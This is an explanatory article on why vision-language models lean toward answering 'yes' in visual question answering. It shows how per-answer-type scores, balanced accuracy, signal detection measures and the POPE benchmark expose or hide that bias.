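# Yes/no questions in few-shot visual question answering: why models lean toward "yes" and how scores by answer type show it

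## Visual question answering, its three answer types and few-shot testing

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image with the short answer that people looking at the same image would give. Researchers use it to test whether models that combine vision and language understand what a picture shows. The best-known VQA benchmark, VQAv2, sorts questions by their answers into three types: Yes/No, Number and Other.

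*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), the paper that proposed free-form visual question answering, gives three questions that would fit a photograph of a pepperoni pizza cut into eight slices. "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" has the answer "no" and counts as Yes/No. "How many slices of pizza are there?" has the answer "8" and counts as Number. "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?" might have the answer "mozzarella" and counts as Other, the type that includes most open-ended questions, which are not limited to a short given list of answers.

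A yes bias is a tendency to answer "yes" more often than the images warrant. On this pizza, it would appear only as a "yes" to the vegetarian question. That single error would prove little, since the model might have mistaken the pepperoni for tomato. The bias becomes visible over many photographs, when the model calls both the pepperoni pizza and the margherita vegetarian and is marked correct on the margherita without having recognized what is on it. Its answers about slices and cheese could still look sensible, because "yes" is not a plausible reply to either question. In a cruder failure, a model answers "yes" to such questions anyway. *LIVE* (2024), a paper on condensing demonstrations into a learned vector, counted 111 cases in which one method answered Number and Other questions with "yes" or "no".

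### The dataset and its labels

Agrawal and colleagues built the 2015 dataset on 204,721 photographs from MS COCO, a collection of scenes that each contain several objects, plus 50,000 clip-art scenes. Paid online workers wrote three questions per image, with instructions to stump an imaginary "smart robot" with something any human could easily answer while looking at the scene. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase. The photographs have 614,163 questions, of which about 38% are Yes/No, 12% are Number and roughly half are Other. About 89% of the answers are a single word.

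Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, then nearly doubled the collection by pairing most questions with a second, similar photograph that has a different answer, and collected ten new answers for each added pairing. The resulting dataset, VQAv2, was released in full in April 2017. It has 1,105,904 questions and 11,059,040 human answers on the same 204,721 photographs, according to the VQA home page. The questions are split into 443,757 for training, 214,354 for validation and 447,793 for testing. The VQA download page offers annotations only for the training and validation questions.

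Each annotated question has two labels. The question type comes from the question's opening words, such as "how many" or "what color is the", and the answer type comes from the answer. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, define Yes/No questions as those whose answers are "yes" or "no", Number questions as those whose answers are numbers, and Other as the rest. The two labels usually correspond, though "Is the cat black or white?" opens like a Yes/No question but belongs to Other. A model under test isn't given the answer type, so it has to work out from the question's wording alone when to answer "yes" or "no".

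Many questions in the Number category require no counting. *Interpretable Counting for Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports 57,606 training questions with a number as the answer, about 13% of the total, including some like "what is the number of the bus?", which requires reading. The standard score combines such reading questions with real counting questions, so a low Number score alone doesn't show whether a model is poor at counting or at reading.

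### Scoring against ten people who disagree

Ten annotators often give more than one answer to the same question, so the benchmark awards partial credit. For any answer a model returns,

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of humans who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

The official code leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, computes this score against the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. This is meant to keep machine scores comparable with human ones, since a person's answer can only be checked against the other nine.

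Averaging over the ten subsets changes the scores slightly. If three of the ten annotators answered "yes", three of the subsets contain only two of those votes, and "yes" scores 2/3 in each. The other seven contain all three, and "yes" scores 1. The average is 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.9. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, give the full scale, in which one vote scores 30%, two votes 60%, three votes 90%, and four or more 100%.

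Under this scale, both answers to a Yes/No question can be right at once. The table shows this for questions where "no" is the majority answer.

| Annotators saying "no" | Annotators saying "yes" | Credit for "no" | Credit for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 8 | 2 | 100% | 60% |
| 7 | 3 | 100% | 90% |
| 6 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

The case in the last row does occur in the dataset. Jolly and colleagues print a question on which most annotators said "no" but a model that answers "yes" still scores 100%. They object that the metric ignores which answer the majority chose, and for Yes/No questions the objection is a good one. When annotators favor "no" by six to four, a model that answers "yes" still gets full marks, and at seven to three it loses only a tenth of a point. It scores zero only when none of the ten annotators said "yes". A system that answers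 "yes" to every question without looking at the image gets the same partial credit, which raises the always-yes baseline. The size of the effect depends on how often annotators disagree, which is fairly rare on Yes/No questions. Agrawal and colleagues put human agreement above 95% on these questions, compared with less than 76% on Other questions.

Some of that gap comes from string matching rather than disagreement about the picture. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official code makes answers lowercase, turns number words into digits, and removes articles and most punctuation, then requires an exact match. "Yes." becomes "yes" and counts, but "Yes, it is" stays a three-word string and gets no credit unless an annotator wrote the same. On Other questions, "happy" gets no credit where the annotators wrote "joyful". The *VQAv2* page of EvalScope, a toolkit for benchmarking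 multimodal models, still lists this soft accuracy as the primary metric, alongside a normalized exact match.

### From an image and a question to an answer

Early systems picked an answer from a fixed list. In the main model of the 2015 paper, one neural network turned the image into a string of numbers and a second did the same for the question. The model multiplied the two strings element by element and passed the product to a classifier, which assigned a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the data and chose the most probable. Those 1,000 covered 82.67% of the answers people had given, and the model could not give any other answer. Later work often used a list of 3,129 answers. *An Entropy Clustering Approach for Assessing Visual Question Difficulty* (2020) explains that these are the answers that occur at least eight times in the VQAv2 training set. "Yes" and "no"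 are two entries on such a list, alongside "2" and "white", and nothing in the design limits the classifier to those two when a question opens with "Is there".

*CLIP Models are Few-shot Learners* (Song, Dong and colleagues, 2022) presents another way to score a list of candidate answers. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to measure how well a text fits an image, and it cannot produce an answer by itself. The method rewrites the question as a statement with a gap ("The cheese on the pizza is ..."), uses a language model to remove implausible candidates, and puts each remaining one into the gap. CLIP then compares the completed sentences with the photograph, and the candidate whose sentence fits best is taken as the answer.

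Newer vision-language models mostly generate text. Gupta, Storkey and Lapata (2025), in *Meta-Adaptive Prompt Distillation for Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*, describe the usual build: a vision encoder, a large language model, and a connecting module between them. The encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. The connector converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model then writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For Flamingo, a model from DeepMind and an early success at learning from a few image-text examples, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, write the probability of a text *y* given images *x* as

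$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell},\ x_{\leq \ell})$$

Here $y_\ell$ is the token at position $\ell$, $y_{<\ell}$ is all the tokens before it, and $x_{\leq \ell}$ is the images that come before it in the sequence. If the model answers the vegetarian question in one word, the answer depends on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at a single position. Both probabilities depend on the photograph and the wording, but the formula doesn't specify how much each contributes. A model can therefore satisfy the formula even if its confidence in "yes" comes almost entirely from the text.

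A model that generates text can also score a fixed list of answers. Alayrac and colleagues used both methods with Flamingo. For open-ended tasks, the model generated text freely using beam search, which keeps several partial answers in play and returns the most probable complete one. For tasks with a closed set of answers, they computed the probability of each permitted answer and took the highest. On yes/no questions, free generation can produce "it looks that way", which exact matching marks as wrong, whereas comparing "yes" with "no" always produces one or the other. Evaluators who use free generation try to get the expected format by instructing the model. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) told models, where needed, to answer with "a single word or phrase", but they still show a correct reply from OpenFlamingo that was marked wrong because it had two words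 and the reference had one.

### Zero-shot, in-context learning and tuning

The usual terms for testing with few examples come from work on text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, calls a test zero-shot when the model gets an instruction but no solved examples, and few-shot when the prompt also contains a few solved examples, or demonstrations. In few-shot testing, the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, do not change. Using demonstrations in this way is called in-context learning.

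In VQA, a demonstration consists of an image, a question and its answer. Huang and colleagues start the prompt with a general system instruction, followed by the demonstrations, an optional further instruction, and finally the image and question to be answered. For the pizza, a four-shot prompt would show four other photographs with their questions and answers, then the pizza and "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" The four examples can be chosen at random or by searching for ones that resemble the new one. The demonstrations do not change the model itself.

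Huang and colleagues also distinguish tasks that are well defined without demonstrations from tasks that are not. A model asked to label an object with an invented category name cannot know the name until it sees an example. In VQA, however, a question such as whether a pizza is vegetarian has an answer even without demonstrations. Demonstrations that raise a VQA score may therefore only show the model what form an answer should take.

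Few-shot tuning, by contrast, trains on the handful of examples, updating some of the model's weights or a learned prompt and usually leaving most of the model unchanged. Gupta and colleagues use soft prompts, which are vectors that take the place of words in the input but don't correspond to any words. At test time, they train these vectors and a small module that connects them to the image for a few steps on the examples. Together these have about 24 million parameters, while the language model's roughly seven billion stay frozen. Song and colleagues adjust only about 0.3 million of CLIP's more than 100 million parameters, all of them bias and normalization terms, which shift and rescale signals inside the network.

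A "shot" is one solved example, but papers count shots differently, so four-shot scores from two papers can reflect very different numbers and mixes of examples. In Flamingo's in-context tests, four shots are four image-text pairs. Song and colleagues count shots per class, and they define a class as a combination of one of 65 question types with one of the three answer types, which makes 195 classes. One shot is therefore 195 examples and four shots are 780, of which they train on only part and use the rest to check progress. Their scheme also gives each answer type a third of the examples, although Number questions make up only about 13% of the VQAv2 training set.

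Alayrac and colleagues call a Flamingo prompt "zero-shot" when it contains two examples from the task with the images removed. The prompt therefore still gives the model the form of an answer and two particular answers. Their zero-shot and four-shot results compare two text-only examples with four that include images.

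## What accuracy by answer type reveals and what it hides

The overall VQA score is the average credit over all questions, which makes it a weighted sum of the scores on the three answer types:

$$A = w_{\text{Y/N}}\,A_{\text{Y/N}} + w_{\text{Num}}\,A_{\text{Num}} + w_{\text{Oth}}\,A_{\text{Oth}}$$

Each *A* on the right is the average credit on one answer type, and each *w* is that type's share of the questions. *Which visual questions are difficult to answer?* (Terao, Tamaki and colleagues, 2020) reports 80,541 Yes/No, 28,134 Number and 105,679 Other questions in the VQAv2 validation set. Dividing each count by the total of 214,354 gives weights of 0.376, 0.131 and 0.493. *Visual Question Answering with Prior Class Semantics* (2020) likewise reports that over 37% of VQAv2 questions are answered by "yes" or "no" and another 13% by a number.

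The formula reproduces published totals. The main model that Terao and colleagues tested scored 84.52 on Yes/No, 47.55 on Number and 59.78 on Other. Multiplying these scores by their weights gives 31.76, 6.24 and 29.47, which add up to the reported overall score of 67.47. To gain one point overall, a model needs about 2 more points on Other, 2.7 on Yes/No or 7.6 on Number, so it can be quite bad at counting with little effect on its total.

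These weights apply only to the validation set. The test set's annotations aren't public, but its weights can be estimated from published scores. Goyal and colleagues report results by answer type for four systems on test-standard, the part of the test set they ask later papers to use. All four systems' results fit weights of about 0.41 for Yes/No, 0.11 for Number and 0.48 for Other. Yes/No has the highest scores and a larger weight than on the validation set, so the same scores by type can give a total more than two points higher on test-standard.

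### The score of a system that always answers "yes"

One of those four systems answers every question with "yes", the most common training answer. Goyal and colleagues report that it scores 24.04 overall on the balanced validation data of VQAv2. It scored 27.38 on the older, unbalanced validation data.

They don't split these two totals by type, but the Yes/No score can be estimated closely from the weight of each type. If the system scored nothing outside Yes/No, its Yes/No score on the balanced data would have to be 24.04 / 0.376, or 64%. It does score a little on the other types, presumably because annotators occasionally answered "yes" to those questions. On test-standard, the published scores are 61.20 on Yes/No, 0.36 on Number and 1.17 on Other, for 25.98 overall. Using those Number and Other scores in the validation sum lowers the Yes/No estimate to about 62%.

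Always answering "yes" scored higher on the 2015 dataset. Agrawal and colleagues report 70.81 on Yes/No for this strategy, although only 58.83% of the yes/no answers in their training data were "yes". The two figures come from different splits, but partial credit probably explains much of the gap. Annotators disagree on Yes/No questions more often than one might expect from human agreement above 95%. In the VQAv2 validation set, Terao and colleagues found that all ten annotators gave the same answer to only 41,561 of the 80,541 Yes/No questions, or 52%, which leaves much room for partial credit.

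A Yes/No score should therefore be compared with a floor of about 62, and an Other score with a floor of about 1. The 84.52 and 59.78 in the example above are 25 points apart, but each is about 59% of the way from its floor to 100. Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, show the same distortion with a simulated model on GQA, another VQA dataset. For every question type, the model is set to answer half the questions correctly and guess the rest in proportion to how common each answer is. It scored 75% on question types with two possible answers and close to 50% on a type with many.

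Scores by answer type can locate a weakness that appears in the overall score only as a general drop. Goyal and colleagues took MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA challenge, trained it on the unbalanced data and tested it on both versions of the validation set. Its overall score fell from 60.36 on the unbalanced questions to 54.22 on the balanced ones. Yes/No fell by 10.8 points, from 81.20 to 70.40, while Number and Other each fell by a little over 3. Weighted by each type's share of the questions, Yes/No accounts for about two thirds of the overall loss. The Yes/No score from always answering "yes" also fell, from roughly 70 to 62, so a good part of MCB's Yes/No loss was points that a system could have earned without an image.

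Yes/No accuracy can hide differences between models. Goyal and colleagues note that the top four entries in the 2016 challenge differed by only 0.15 points on Yes/No but by 7.03 on Other. They attribute the similar Yes/No scores to language priors, which are expectations about the answer that a model learns from text and answer statistics.

### A CLIP baseline that scores below "yes"

Few-shot papers often start from a zero-shot score, and here the baseline matters a great deal. Song and colleagues compare their CLIP method, which does far better, with an earlier one by Shen and colleagues. The earlier method only puts the label "question:" before the question and "answer:" before each candidate answer, without rewriting the question as a statement. The table compares the earlier method's scores with those of two systems that ignore the question.

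| System, VQAv2 validation | Yes/No | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (Goyal and colleagues) | about 62 (derived) | under 1 | about 1 | 24.04 |
| Model given only the image (Terao and colleagues) | 64.21 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 24.65 |
| CLIP Res101, generic template (Song and colleagues) | 53.01 | 6.67 | 0.96 | 21.26 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, generic template | 53.89 | 7.67 | 0.70 | 21.40 |
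| CLIP Res50x16, generic template | 56.16 | 9.76 | 1.39 | 23.07 |

All three CLIP versions score below a system that always answers "yes". The always-yes score comes from Goyal and colleagues and the CLIP scores from Song and colleagues, but both used the same validation questions. Song and colleagues describe the generic-template results as barely better than random guessing, which is too favorable because always answering "yes" scores higher.

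CLIP does worse than the always-yes baseline on Yes/No questions, though a reader who saw only the Yes/No column might think it could handle simple questions and failed on harder ones. Compared with always-yes, the best version gains about 1.2 points of overall accuracy on Number questions and loses about 2.3 on Yes/No questions. Yes/No questions still account for 21.1 of its 23.07 points.

It is less clear why CLIP falls below the floor. CLIP chose from the usual list of 3,129 answers, so it may have answered some Yes/No questions with a color or a number. It may also have chosen "yes" and "no" almost at random, or leaned toward "no". Any of these would lower the Yes/No score, so we can't identify the cause from the score alone.

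The same weights reproduce the printed totals for the two ResNet versions (Res101 and Res50x16) to within 0.01, but they give 21.60 for ViT-B/16, where the table has 21.40. One of the four printed numbers in that row is probably wrong. The comparison holds either way, since both totals are well below 24.04.

### When Yes/No rises and Other stays put

The breakdown was most useful in a dispute about whether certain training methods made models look at the image. The methods were tested on VQA-CP ("changing priors"), a rearrangement of the VQA data in which the common answers change between training and testing. Its makers grouped questions by their opening words and answer, then assigned each group to either the training or the test set. In the second version, built from VQAv2, "no" is the more common yes/no answer in training and "yes" is more common in the test, so a model that has learned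 to favor "no" will do badly.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, seemed to fix this by grounding, which means making the model base its answers on the relevant parts of the image. HINT trains a model so that the regions that most influence its answer match the ones people considered important. SCR penalizes a model when the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one, or when the important region supports a wrong answer more than the correct one. Both methods raised overall accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points.

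Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one variant they reversed the importance scores, so the model learned to attend to regions people had considered irrelevant. In another they assigned the scores at random. They also tried a method that used no regions. Alongside the usual training, it trained the model to give every answer a score of zero on 1% of the data.

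| Training method, VQA-CP test | Yes/No | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 | 40.1 |
| HINT, relevant regions | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 | 48.2 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 67.2 | 13.5 | 47.1 | 48.0 |
| HINT, random regions | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| SCR, relevant regions | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 | 49.1 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 73.4 | 11.5 | 46.4 | 49.2 |
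| SCR, random regions | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 | 49.1 |
| Zero scores on 1% of data | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 | 48.9 |

With the relevant regions, Yes/No accuracy rose from 41.1 to 65.2 under HINT and to 70.3 under SCR, while accuracy on Other questions rose by less than a point. If the models had learned to rely on the right regions, accuracy on questions about colors and objects should have risen too. Irrelevant and random regions worked just as well overall and slightly better on Yes/No questions. Shrestha and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the variants of either method.

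Shrestha and colleagues hypothesize that the extra training weakened the model's habit of answering "no", which raises accuracy on a test where "yes" is more common. Other results are consistent with this. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0 to 73.9 with HINT and 75.9 with SCR. On ordinary VQAv2, where answer patterns are the same in training and testing, both methods lowered validation accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3. If the methods had made the model better at using the images, these scores should have risen. A direct test of the hypothesis would count how often each model answered "yes" before and after the extra training.

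In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) tested a program on VQA-CP without giving it the images. It used only a question's opening words and drew an answer at random, favoring answers that had been rare after those words in training. It scored 83.25 on Yes/No and 49.30 on Number, better than any published method they listed, but 0.02 on Other. They recommend that researchers analyze only the Other questions on VQA-CP. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't an independent confirmation, though the experiment is different.

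Reich and Schultz (2024) later defended grounding in part in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. They argue that the usual tests were unfair because the models relied on a separate detector to list the objects in an image, and that list often lacked the object in question. In their experiments on GQA, only about 26% of the test questions with shifted answer frequencies came with all the relevant visual information. They corrected the missing or mislabeled objects in the training data and tested on that 26%. HINT then improved accuracy from 62.54 to 64.17, and the newer method VisFIS improved it to 68.84. With the ordinary training data, HINT had slightly lowered accuracy on the same questions.

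So grounding can help when the detector has found what the question is about. But this doesn't show that grounding produced the 24-point and 29-point gains on Yes/No in VQA-CP, since random regions matched them. Reich and Schultz followed the critics' advice and tested only on Other questions in their secondary experiments on VQA data.

### Two models with the same 62%

In VQA-CP, researchers knew which answers were more common in the training and test sets, and they had a baseline for comparison. A single Yes/No score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't include the answer distributions or a baseline.

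Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, 620 with the true answer "yes" and 380 with "no", and gives no partial credit. A model that always says "yes" gets 620 right. A weak model that is correct on 62% of each group gets about 384 of the true-yes questions and 236 of the true-no questions, also 620 in total. Both score 62%, but only the second has learned even a little about the images, so the two would need quite different fixes.

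Partial credit makes Yes/No scores on VQAv2 even harder to interpret. Teney and colleagues also ran their random program on the balanced validation data. It scored 65.55 on Yes/No when it drew answers in proportion to their frequency in training, and 64.11 when it favored rare answers. Neither version looks at the image or always answers "yes". A Yes/No score in the low or middle 60s could therefore come from a model that always says "yes", one that guesses between the two words, or one that gets some information from the image and favors neither answer.

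A high score on yes/no questions shows that a model doesn't always answer "yes", but the model can still lean strongly that way. In the test of 1,000 questions, a model could score 85% by correctly answering all 620 questions whose answer is "yes" and only 230 of the 380 whose answer is "no". It would then get about two in five of the "no" questions wrong.

The Other score can give reason to doubt a Yes/No score. A model with 62% on Yes/No and 1% on Other probably uses little information from the image. But a model could describe colors and objects well and still answer "yes" too often when asked whether something is there, and another could score low on Other only because it phrases its answers differently from the annotators.

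### Averaging over finer question types

Part of the trouble is that three types are very coarse. "Is there a dog?" and "Does she look happy?" both count as Yes/No, though they test different abilities. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, built a dataset called TDIUC, with 1,654,167 questions in 12 types according to the task, such as counting, color, sport recognition and object presence. They proposed scoring each type separately and then averaging the type scores with equal weight:

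$$\text{mean-per-type} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t$$

Here *T* is the number of types and $A_t$ is the accuracy on type *t*. They also report the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if accuracy on any one type is very low.

Weighting every question type equally removes the advantage of doing well on the most common types. Always answering "yes" scores 21.14% on TDIUC by simple accuracy and 11.10% by the arithmetic mean across types. It scores zero by the harmonic mean because it gets no answers right on several types. Equal weights also change how real models rank. A simple network without attention, the mechanism that lets a model weight some parts of an image more than others, scored higher than a version of MCB on simple accuracy (81.07 to 79.20) but lower on mean-per-type accuracy (60.87 to 65.75). Kafle and Kanan trace its advantage on simple accuracy to two large categories, object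 presence and "absurd" questions, which ask about things that aren't in the image.

Equal weighting would also change the CLIP comparison. When the three VQAv2 types count equally, the best generic-template version scores 22.4 and always answering "yes" scores about 21.3, so CLIP moves ahead because of its Number score. The other two versions still score lower than always answering "yes". This reordering comes from the weighting alone, which is a good reason to print the type scores next to any average.

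A drawback of this method is that each question type counts for a twelfth of the average, even though TDIUC has 657,134 object-presence questions and only 521 about what objects can be used for. A handful of answers in the smallest type can change the average as much as thousands in the largest.

More importantly for yes bias, finer question types still mix questions whose correct answer is "yes" with questions whose correct answer is "no". Half of the object-presence questions in TDIUC have the answer "yes", so a system that always answers "yes" gets 50% on them. Kafle and Kanan offer a second correction, which computes accuracy separately for each distinct answer within a type and then averages the results. The always-yes system still gets 50% on object presence, because its accuracy is 100% on the "yes" questions and 0% on the "no" questions.

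The separate accuracies are more informative than their average. Kafle and Kanan took the full version of MCB, trained on the 2015 VQA photographs and a second collection, and tested it on TDIUC's object-presence questions. It got 86.3% right when the answer was "yes" and 11.2% right when the answer was "no". The model was saying "yes" to most questions of both kinds, but its average of just under 49% is close to what random guessing would score. After training on TDIUC's balanced questions, it scored 95.02% on "yes" questions and 92.26% on "no" questions.

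Vickers and colleagues recommend a measure called informedness, which gives no credit for guessing or for favoring the common answer. For yes/no questions, it is the accuracy on true-yes questions plus the accuracy on true-no questions, minus 1. In the example of 1,000 questions, the always-yes model gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the even-handed one gets 0.62 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.24, so informedness distinguishes two models that accuracy could not. MCB before retraining gets −0.025. But a model that always says "no" also gets 0, so finding which way a model leans still requires counting its "yes" answers.

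## Measuring how far a model leans toward yes

The simplest measure of a lean is the yes-rate, the share of yes/no questions that a model answers with "yes".

A model's yes-rate is informative only when compared with the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". *BinaryVQA* (Borji, 2023) contains 7,800 yes/no questions about 1,024 images, and the correct answer to 4,897 of the questions (62.8%) is "yes". A model that answers "yes" 63% of the time would be close to the correct share on this test, but 13 points above it on a test with equal numbers of each answer. The paper's simple baseline model scored 62%, which a system could match by always answering "yes".

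*HallusionBench* (2023), a benchmark of visual illusions and misleading questions, measures the lean toward "yes" by subtracting the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" from the share the model answers "yes". The result equals the number of wrong "yes" answers minus the number of wrong "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. A model that makes the two errors equally often therefore scores zero, however many errors it makes. *HallusionBench* also measures the share of a model's wrong answers that are "yes".

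### The two rates behind the measures

All the common measures except paired accuracy can be computed from two rates and the true share of "yes". Let *H* be the share of true-yes questions that a model answers with "yes", and *F* the share of true-no questions that it answers with "yes". Accuracy on true-yes questions is then *H*, and accuracy on true-no questions is 1 − *F*. If a share π of the questions has the true answer "yes", then

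$$\text{yes-rate} = \pi H + (1-\pi)F, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[H + (1 - F)]$$

Balanced accuracy is the average over distinct answers that Kafle and Kanan proposed, applied to yes/no questions. Always answering "yes" therefore scores 50% on any test, including Borji's. Informedness, *H* − *F*, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two measures rank models identically.

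Paired accuracy requires a specially built test. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmarks whose questions come in minimally different pairs, one with the true answer "yes" and one with "no". A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0% and one that guesses at random scores 25%, although both score 50% on ordinary accuracy. On Winoground, a test of word order in captions, the open 2023 model LLaVA-1.5-7B got 53% of single questions right but only 7% of pairs.

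Paired accuracy can't exceed the smaller of *H* and 1 − *F*, and it can't fall below *H* − *F*, which is the informedness. Its exact value between these limits depends on whether the model's errors occur in the same pairs or different ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A model can have low balanced accuracy because it can't tell present objects from absent ones, or because it tells them apart fairly well but says "yes" on too little evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments, separates these two causes.

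Suppose that a model has a score for how strongly the evidence favors "yes", and answers "yes" whenever the score exceeds a threshold. If the model answers with a single token, a natural score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Scores on true-yes questions scatter around some average, and scores on true-no questions scatter around a lower one. The theory assumes that both scatters follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages:

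$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A negative *c* means the threshold is low and the model leans toward "yes".

A model with *H* = 0.84 and *F* = 0.16 has a d′ of 2 and a *c* of 0. If its threshold drops by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, *H* rises to 0.98 and *F* to 0.50. Its balanced accuracy falls from 84% to 74%, which makes the model look weaker, although its d′ is still 2 and only *c* has changed, from 0 to −1.

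Real models may not fit the central assumption exactly. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested it on language models that judged texts, and it held approximately. Manipulations intended to bias the answers mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. This supports the assumption, though the task did not involve images.

The formulas also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because *z* is infinite there. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard fix, the log-linear correction, which adds half a "yes" and half a "no" to each group of questions before computing the rates. For a model that always answers "yes", the corrected *c* then depends on the size of the test. It is about −2.6 with 100 questions of each kind and about −3.4 with 1,500, though the model behaves the same way in both.

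### MCB before and after balanced training

MCB's scores on Kafle and Kanan's object-presence questions show what the extra measures add. Before balanced training, its 86.3% on true-yes questions and 11.2% on true-no questions make *H* 0.863 and *F* 1 − 0.112, or 0.888:

$$d' = 1.094 - 1.216 = -0.12, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.094 + 1.216) = -1.15$$

Afterwards, its 95.02% and 92.26% make *H* 0.950 and *F* 0.077:

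$$d' = 1.647 + 1.423 = 3.07, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.647 - 1.423) = -0.11$$

| Measure, object-presence questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate (true share 50%) | 87.6% | 51.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 48.8% | 93.6% |
| Share of wrong answers that are "yes" | 87% | 61% |
| Sensitivity d′ | −0.12 | 3.07 |
| Criterion *c* | −1.15 | −0.11 |

MCB's d′ was near zero, so raising its threshold for "yes" would only have made it say "no" more often to present and absent objects alike, leaving its accuracy at about 50%. Judging by the yes-rate alone, a reader would conclude that MCB's problem was its readiness to say "yes". The retrained model leaned much less toward "yes" and had also learned to tell present objects from absent ones.

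Kafle and Kanan credit the balance of the new training data. Balance may well explain the change in *c*, but the new data also contained several hundred thousand object-presence questions, and training on that many could have raised d′ even if the answers had been unbalanced. Their comparison can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of the added questions.

The "before" figures are also based on the assumption that every wrong answer to a true-no question was "yes". MCB chose from a long list of answers, so a few of its errors may have been other words. If so, the true *F* is a little lower than 0.888, and the slightly negative d′ could be zero or just above it.

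A clearly negative d′ means that a model says "yes" more often when the answer is "no" than when it is "yes". Rayeed and colleagues showed 18 models two animal photographs side by side and asked whether they were of the same individual. In the hard condition, photographs of different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal looked different. Seventeen of the 18 models scored below chance, which on balanced questions means a negative d′. A lean toward "yes" can't produce that, since always saying "yes" scores 50%. The models were probably judging by overall appearance, which was misleading in this condition.

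More recent models also have lopsided scores, as MCB did in 2016. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) asked vision-language models whether a visual illusion was present, using both genuine illusions and images altered so that the illusion no longer holds. The models were nearly perfect on the genuine illusions and well below chance on the altered images.

### POPE and its three kinds of absent object

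Most published yes-rates come from POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 COCO photographs with more than three labeled objects each and wrote six questions per photograph, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three ask about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

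The absent objects come from one of three sampling methods, which gives three versions, or splits, of 3,000 questions:

- In the random split, they are any objects not in the photograph.
- In the popular split, they are the most frequent objects in the whole dataset that this photograph lacks.
- In the adversarial split, they are the absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the photograph. A snowboarding scene might come with a question about skis.

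Li and colleagues tested five models of the time. The true share of "yes" is 50% throughout.

| Yes-rate on POPE, 2023 | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA | 95.4% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 96.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 55.2% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.8% | 64.1% | 66.7% |

Three of the five models said "yes" to almost everything. LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, answered "no" to only 27 of the 3,000 adversarial questions, but 25 of those 27 answers were correct. Its d′ is about 0.8 after the log-linear correction, so it may have had some ability to tell when an object was absent that its accuracy of 50.8% doesn't show. This estimate is shaky, though, because it depends on only 27 answers.

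InstructBLIP shows the effect of the splits more clearly. It answered "yes" for 93% or 94% of the present objects in every split. Its "yes" answers for absent objects rose from 16% in the random split to 45% in the adversarial one, which accounts for the whole increase in its yes-rate. Its threshold barely moved relative to the scores of present objects, yet *c* fell from −0.29 to −0.68, as it would if the threshold had dropped. This happened because the absent objects were more plausible, which raised their average score and, with it, the midpoint from which *c* is measured. Values of *c* are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same questions.

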